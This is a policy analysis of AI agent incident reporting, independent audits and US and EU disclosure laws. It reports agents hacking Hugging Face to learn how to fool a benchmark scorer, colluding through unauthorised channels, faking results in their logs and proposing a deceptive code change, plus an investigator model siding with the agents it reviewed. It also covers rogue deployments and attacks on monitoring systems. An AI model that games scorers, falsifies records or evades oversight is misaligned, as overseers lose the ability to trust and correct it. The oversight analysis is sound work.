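As evidence of the danger, Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They consider this even more concerning than the Hugging Face break-in. That may prove right, but a research demonstration doesn't show how often open-weight agents cause harm in practice. Nobody has the reports needed to answer that question, which is Matias and Zhang's point.

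Requiring every business that uses an agent to report failures would be expensive, and most reports would be trivial. Matias and Zhang make more modest suggestions: make reporting cheaper, agree on what a report should contain, and set rules on conflicts of interest. They warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can encourage models to mislead investigators. If so, investigators shouldn't rely on an agent's explanation of its own failure. Anthropic found something similar when it questioned Mythos 5. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

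Small businesses might reasonably be asked to report an incident if it involves loss of money, exposure of personal data or contact with an emergency service. The owner of a travel agency could describe such an incident in a short online form, so a regulator would learn about the AI booking agent's failures from someone other than its developer.

### Would candid reports feed lawsuits?

A good incident report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company might therefore report late, write vaguely or not look very hard for problems.

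Companies face a real legal threat, but its size is uncertain. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Clayton says that if a company's product hacks a website, "you are responsible". But the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta think this makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when an agent acts by itself, and that companies now mostly face no liability for breakouts.

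Fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain most of the delays in the table. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the police tip for 72 days, so the company couldn't have been withholding it for legal reasons during that time. Anthropic notified the victims of the three hacking incidents within four days of finding them, despite the risk that the victims would sue. OpenAI said it stayed silent for a month in Australia because it wanted to finish investigating. Fear of liability could still discourage a company from searching its old transcripts, which would be hard to see from outside.

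Aviation has dealt with the same problem for decades. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA confidential reports of close calls and their own mistakes, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed a report within ten days of committing or discovering it. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

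After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and federal law separately bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can still use its investigators' factual findings in court, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause.

The comparison has limits. A pilot who reports a mistake is usually an individual with a licence to lose, while an AI developer is a company that may have profited from moving too fast. Airlines also can't easily hide a crash, whereas the organisations that Claude hacked didn't know it had happened. If a law kept AI incident reports secret from the people affected, they might never learn that they had a claim.

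Near-misses are the best candidates for aviation-style protection. They harm no one outside the company, so keeping the reports confidential deprives no one of compensation, and the reports would be most useful to other developers. They should probably go to a body that doesn't punish companies, like NASA, which receives such reports in aviation. NIST could fill that role more easily than the NSA or a state attorney general.

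The protection should be narrower once an agent has reached someone else's system. The developer could keep its analysis of the cause out of court, but the victim would receive the dates, the affected systems and the relevant logs, and could use them to sue. Lawmakers could also copy the ten-day condition. Anthropic would have kept its protection because it told the Philadelphia police after nine days, but OpenAI would have lost its protection in Australia, where it said nothing for a month.

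## What does outside access reveal that documents do not?

An incident report is a developer's account of its own agent. Outsiders need access to check it, and what they can learn depends on what the developer lets them examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that outside auditors of leading models mostly had only black-box access, which let them send requests and read the answers. The paper argued that auditors could learn much more from white-box access, which covers the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers how the company built, tested and deployed the system.

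### Four degrees of access

For an agent, it helps to separate the public product from a version with its safeguards switched off. Applied to the booking agent, the degrees look roughly like this:

| What the outsider can examine | A question it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Does the agent obey an instruction hidden in a hotel's page? | Whether the model or a separate filter stopped a failed attack |
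| A version without safeguards | What would the model do if an attacker got past the filters? | Whether extra training would bring out other abilities |
| The model's internals | Does the model have abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out? | How the company uses and monitors the agent |
| Logs, internal documents and staff | What have agents already done, and who noticed? | How the agent would behave in situations that haven't arisen |

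Anyone can try to trick the public product, but a good result is hard to interpret, because the model may have detected the trick or a filter may have removed it.

The most thorough tests of a model use its weights. An auditor who has them can calculate which small change to a web page would make the model most likely to obey an instruction on the page, instead of guessing at wordings. The auditor can also give the model a little extra training. If it refused to help with a fraud before the training but helps competently afterwards, it probably had the ability all along.

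The lack of this kind of access limited one of the earliest outside tests, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) work with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC, where METR began, as saying that it would need to experiment on the final version OpenAI launched and do its own extra training before it could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

Evaluators have since gained better access to models' reasoning, company documents and staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't doing badly on purpose, a possibility that a test score alone can't rule out. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the evaluation, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted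 version and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. Nobody could test these conclusions with a public product, because they depend on each company's internal permissions and monitoring.

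### Six days inside OpenAI

On 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results of the outside assessment that OpenAI had announced after the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question, which is reasonable but also encourages an answer that partly blames the test.

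The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

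OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They came back twice, because each time they found that they hadn't seen enough.

| Visit | Records of individual agents | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | How agents reasoned and organised themselves, but from a minority of the activity |
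| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly the whole course of events, including records that agents had falsified |

To check whether the second set was complete, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to find the sender of each. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to agents in their set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand. This time they could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them.

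That check may be the most useful part of the method for future investigators. OpenAI had picked the earlier records by searching for signs of the intrusion, and nothing suggests it was trying to mislead anyone. But an outsider who accepted those records as complete would have missed most of what happened.

The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and had thousands of pages of reasoning from the model behind about 95% of the attack. But they could not run the model or ask it questions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers too. Since the model was encrypted, OpenAI presumably kept a copy, which a later investigation could still run.

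### What the agents did, and why

Many of the agents had been set a hacking task, drawn from a benchmark, that was impossible to complete as instructed. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs make the task impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

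In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make cheating look legitimate. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The main motive was classified as getting information about the scorer for about 60% of these agents, and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to inspect these classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate, so the order is more reliable than the percentages.

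The difference matters for prevention because storing answers somewhere safer could stop agents from stealing them, but it wouldn't help much if agents attack outside systems to learn how to fool a scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents were trying to fool.

Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

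At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained results that an agent had deliberately faked. An agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, only rarely about fooling people. But an investigator who relies on an agent's log needs to know that the agent may have altered it. The investigators learned about the faked results only on their third visit, so a report written after the first visit would have omitted them.

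### Using a suspect as an investigator

Three people could not read 1,300 records in six days, since many ran to millions of words or more. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. OpenAI first had to switch off the model's hacking filters, because the ordinary version interfered with the work. The computing would have cost about $400,000, but OpenAI provided it free.

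GPT-5.6 Sol had also carried out about 5% of the attack. The investigators found it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested the first may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

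The investigators spot-checked the model's work where they could and didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Adding a second model from another developer would have been sensible, although it might share the weakness.

### What the two reports left out

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers what the outside investigators couldn't, such as why the safeguards failed and what the company would change. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

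The outside report quotes the agents directly. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's version for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models. Without such quotations, readers have to rely on a company's account of why its agents acted as they did.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except the high-level scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, it removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The statement helps because readers at least know that the investigators had a chance to object.

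OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement when drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Readers disagreed about how much this matters. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls the work "an excellent precedent". In comments on the piece on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that nobody should call a report independent when its subject can edit it and refuse access next time. Another thinks the investigation is limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

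The second view seems more accurate about the findings, since OpenAI handed over more data after the investigators complained and the published report is unflattering. The first reader's objection applies more strongly to the scope. The investigators had agreed not to examine the failure of OpenAI's safeguards, so no redaction was needed to keep it out of the report.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

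A month later, one of the investigators, Cotra (2026), argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were asking too much of verification. She writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Scientists have no settled way to measure that risk, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark because its training taught it to pass. She thinks outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible.

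She expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another in enough detail to copy what works, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate over safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

Cotra concedes that full openness isn't possible, because evaluators have limited time and companies will redact trade secrets. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code. Readers still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but Cotra believes a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as her own. That seems optimistic, given that OpenAI removed most of the private version's extracts, although she couldn't read most of the records herself.

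Cotra works for METR, which does the kind of investigation she recommends, though she writes that the views are her own. METR's experience with Anthropic supports her. In a March review, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The review also made two points that a one-word verdict of "verified" would have left out: METR found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, and it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

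Her argument applies less well to many claims about ordinary products. "The agent cannot charge a card without the traveller's approval" is precise enough to test today, without an agreed science of catastrophic risk or a theory of how AI might escape control. Customers need somebody to verify claims like this one now.

### The case for confidential audits

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. METR (2026) describes how an outside researcher attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR described the exercise. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, some METR staff received a redacted copy, and the public received a summary. Publishing the full report would have shown attackers the remaining weaknesses, and future models might have learned from it.

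Confidentiality may also help an auditor get better evidence. An employee who expects to be quoted in the press will probably say less, and a company's lawyers may refuse to hand over a critical internal review. The 100-odd extracts in METR's private report informed its conclusions even though the public saw only some of them. If auditors insisted on publishing everything, companies might let in fewer auditors, or only those who ask easy questions.

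This is a good argument for keeping some of the evidence private, but not for withholding an audit's existence, scope and conclusions. HubSpot's customers, for example, can't tell whether its unpublished security test was any good. Casper and colleagues argued that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods it used. A company can disclose both without revealing any weaknesses. METR went further in its statement on redactions by telling readers whether the missing material would have changed their view.

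A confidential audit is more useful when the people who receive it can act on it. Anthropic's engineers could fix the flaws in the company's monitoring, but an airline deciding whether to admit an agent can't use a report that only the agent's developer has read.

### Embedded evaluators

METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack and left after six days. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, would work inside a developer and have continuing access to its systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

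Continuing access could reveal problems before they become emergencies. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about two months before the attack, and an evaluator reading training logs might have asked about them. An evaluator at Anthropic might have found Claude's January intrusion before August. But employees at both companies already had access to those logs, so an embedded evaluator would help only if they had enough time, computing power and freedom to examine what staff had overlooked.

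The word "embedded" doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays or what the evaluator may publish. METR's earlier work shows why each matters.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates they could cover and agreed to the questions. An evaluator that has to ask permission for each new question would gain little from working inside the company. Its agreement with the company should at least let the evaluator choose what to examine within a broad subject and publish a list of the requests the company refused.

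METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but six days' work uses $400,000 of computing, and few non-profits could manage without getting it free. Evaluators who depend on a company for computing have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A fixed allowance, promised in advance for a year, would weaken that incentive because the company couldn't cut the allowance after a bad report.

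Publication is probably the hardest of the three. Anthropic's redactions already limited what METR could publish about the company's accelerating research. An embedded evaluator would see more secrets than METR did, so the company would have grounds to redact more. A neutral third person could settle disputes over redactions.

Career prospects can compromise independence too. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, had 13 writers and five advisers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives companies' safety filings. One adviser is now at OpenAI, according to the report's notes. Nothing suggests that this affected the report. Few people have the right expertise, and AI companies want to hire them. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may be lenient with it, and a waiting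 period between the two jobs would reduce that temptation.

Joint exercises offer some protection. METR reports that its early 2026 assessment of four companies gave it more editorial independence than its previous outside evaluations, and it tentatively planned to repeat it late in the year. If four companies agree to the same terms, one that pulls out or demands heavier redactions will stand out. When one company arranges an evaluation privately with one evaluator, outsiders may never learn that anything changed.

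### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside OpenAI. They can pay for an agent and test it as customers, but AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a product's safeguards. A researcher has to make such attempts to find out whether a booking agent obeys hidden instructions or can be talked out of its spending limit. The developer could suspend her account halfway through the study or threaten to sue.

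In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who do safety research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting what they find. The legal promise is not to sue them for that research, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for it. A company can't always tell a researcher from an attacker by looking at their requests, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent reviewers, such as universities, could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a proper appeal.

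They didn't think companies' own research programmes were an adequate substitute, because the company decides who gets access and can favour people whose work it likes. Their proposal would also protect critics whom no company would invite.

Companies have gone furthest in protecting people who report security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that promise not to take legal action over good-faith security research that follows their rules. Many agents in the AI Agent Index have a programme for reporting flaws, but such a programme is a safe harbour only if it includes that promise. A promise about security flaws may not cover a study of how often an agent lies to customers or buys the wrong ticket. A researcher should check whether the policy covers the model's behaviour, and whether it protects her from account suspension as well as from a lawsuit.

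Attackers could easily abuse a safe harbour that covered anyone who claimed to be doing research, which is a reason to attach conditions, such as staying away from other customers' data and reporting dangerous findings privately first. The risk of abuse isn't a strong reason to refuse a safe harbour altogether, since a clause in the terms of service is unlikely to deter someone who wants to commit fraud.

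Agents raise a problem that the 2024 proposal, which was mainly about models, doesn't solve. When a researcher tests a shopping agent on a real website, she also involves the company that owns the site. A promise from Perplexity would not stop Amazon from blocking her or taking her to court. She can avoid this by building imitation websites, as Bai and colleagues did to test three harnesses, but then she learns less about what the agent does on real ones.

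## Which disclosures does the law require, and which agents does it miss?

Outside evaluators mostly get access to AI companies by invitation, which the companies can withdraw. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some disclosure, but they apply mainly to companies that train the largest models, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually has few duties under them.

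### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliated companies' revenue.

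Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all this information.

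Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must follow the framework, which makes previously voluntary commitments binding, but they still decide what it commits them to. For example, the framework must cover the company's approach to using third parties to assess risk, and a company that uses none could apparently comply by saying so.

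Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its report appears to face no fine under the act.

The reports SB 53 requires contain little useful information about agents, because the law regulates models. A report doesn't have to mention tools, permissions, approval settings or stop controls. It is also unclear whether a new harness requires a new report. The law requires one when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, and each large developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. If OpenAI gave an existing model a browser and access to payment cards, the model would be unchanged, and OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. A regulator could reply that the new tools change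 the risk, but OpenAI's argument fits the law's wording better.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who noticed that an agent was exceeding its spending limits would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

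### The EU, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act has a wider scope. It places basic duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever their revenue, and adds more for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet the duties.

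| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What everyone can read | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A summary of the training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
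| What goes to officials | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Technical documentation on request, incident reports and, under the code, full safety frameworks and model reports |
| Outside checks | None required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | Under the code, outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, with exceptions |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

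European officials are therefore likely to receive more information than Californian ones, but the European public may not. Companies that sign the code must publish summaries of their safety documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum is $600 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 broadly follow California's approach. New York can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to PYMNTS' summary of an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. These audits should catch companies that break their own rules, but a company can easily comply with a vague framework. Tam also describes a narrower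 Connecticut law that focuses on internal reporting channels and whistleblowers.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on regulating the most advanced models through published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as examples. If more states adopt SB 53's definitions, their laws will have the same gaps.

### Five agents under these laws

The table shows how the laws apply to five products from the AI Agent Index. One of them, Manus, is a general-purpose agent that carries out tasks on a remote computer. One of its founders said in 2025 that it used both Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

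| Product | Who must report on the model | Must anyone report on the safety of the whole agent? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Apparently not | Whether a major change to the harness requires a new report |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Apparently not | The same |
| Perplexity Comet | The companies that supply its models, if they are large enough | Apparently not | Whether adapting a supplier's model could bring Perplexity under SB 53 |
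| Manus | Anthropic for Claude, and Alibaba for Qwen if the model is large enough | Apparently not | The same, for the company behind Manus |
| HubSpot Breeze | OpenAI | Not for its ordinary uses | What happens if a customer uses it for a high-risk task in the EU |

Anthropic and OpenAI each build both the model and the agent, so the company with the disclosure duties also has the information. But it is unclear whether either would have to publish tests of the finished product. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and its system card in July 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not require that card.

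The other three companies buy at least some of their models. HubSpot's revenue is well above $500 million, but that matters only if it also trains a frontier model. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when determining whether a frontier developer is large, but a company that has never trained a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer when a frontier developer buys it.

Fine-tuning, or giving an existing model extra training, is harder to classify. SB 53 counts the computing power used for a model's original training and for any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this means a company could become a frontier developer by slightly adapting another firm's giant model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself "has used, or intends to use". This suggests that the company must have done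 the heavy training, which also fits the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under the European Commission's clearer guidelines, a company that adapts a model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power.

Even when a report on an agent's model exists, a customer may not be able to find it. Staufer and colleagues weren't sure which model ran inside Perplexity's Comet. SB 53 requires a model's developer to publish its report but doesn't require Perplexity to tell customers which model Comet uses.

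The AI Act helps a little because it requires model developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. OpenAI should therefore give HubSpot documentation, but HubSpot has no general duty to pass it on to its customers. In the EU, all five products can also fall under Article 50's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but this duty doesn't require disclosing how safe the agent is.

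The EU AI Act requires detailed documentation of a whole system if its intended use is high-risk, such as screening job applicants. These duties start in December 2027 for most such uses. Breeze agents mainly handle sales, marketing and customer service, so they would normally be exempt. If a customer used one to screen job applicants, the Act would probably treat the customer as the provider. A small business could then have to document an agent whose inner workings only HubSpot and OpenAI know.

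SB 53's main duties therefore apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products were already the best documented of the five. Manus had only one of eight safety fields filled in the Index, and the company behind it appears to have no duty to disclose the missing information.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill stricter than California's current law, which would have required annual third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

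After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 drew heavily on it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing the law. AI changes so fast that legislating early may lock in the wrong rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules.

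This is a sensible response to uncertainty, as long as somebody verifies compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lacks a systematic way to do so and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for the verifiers by May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by December 2027. Companies will have been filing for more than a year by the first deadline.

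Ziosi and colleagues identify three choices that will shape how SB 53 works in practice: which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. All three affect agents. A framework could promise "appropriate limits on tool use", which nobody can test, or it could name the actions that always need a person's approval. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after. It could propose that coverage depend on an agent's tools as well as a model's training, but only legislators can make that change.

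The people who left the Carnegie project for Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services now work for organisations with a stake in these choices. One of them, Tino Cuéllar, is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Eight days after the report came out, he gave the company's response to California's next set of proposals.

### The first year of filings

The public can't fully review the first year of filings under SB 53, because incident reports and summaries of internal use are confidential and the state's first annual totals aren't due until 2027. Outsiders can still compare a company's published framework with its published model reports. The Midas Project did this when it accused OpenAI of leaving out risk assessments the company had committed to.

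California's first major case against an AI developer over a rogue agent seems to rest on laws that predate SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and mentions no claim under SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

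Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. If those reports help Bonta win, other companies may conclude that publishing similar ones is risky. If he loses, the state will have a stronger reason to write specific duties into law.

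### California's November recommendations

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom released recommendations from state agencies and a panel of four experts. Many of them would move California from trusting companies towards checking them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main ones, including these:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
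- Officials might assign auditors to companies, so that companies couldn't choose their own.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Companies would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours, and would have to report more kinds of incident.

The auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would solve a problem METR had at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only for the regulator. Assigning auditors would solve another problem, which Rif Saurous of METR described at a state Senate hearing. He said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that they can keep working with them.

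The most disputed proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. Because this power could be misused, the report proposes that officials use the least restrictive measure that works and withdraw the order once the danger passes. The company could also ask a court to suspend the order.

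None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Cuéllar said Anthropic was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

It isn't clear how many agent developers the new rules would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News describes rules for major developers of advanced models. The narrower version seems more likely, because the report deals only with catastrophic risk. According to the report, a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms, such as discrimination. Even if it does, testing for everyday errors, such as an agent buying a customer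 the wrong ticket, would have to wait until then.

### Anthropic's bill and the FRONTIER Act

Congress could override much of this. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

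Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would regularly review each company. They would have to register with the Department of Commerce, but Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, expects that without licences, auditors would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft bars companies from paying evaluators a fee that depends on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

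The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The draft would also override state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, complains that the draft is weaker than some existing state laws on internal use and reporting deadlines (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had argued in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. After several days of criticism, it told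 lawmakers that it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. It too would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. But it would set standards for the evaluators and give officials much more power to write detailed rules. Tam mentions several other bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and tests before release, none of which has become law.

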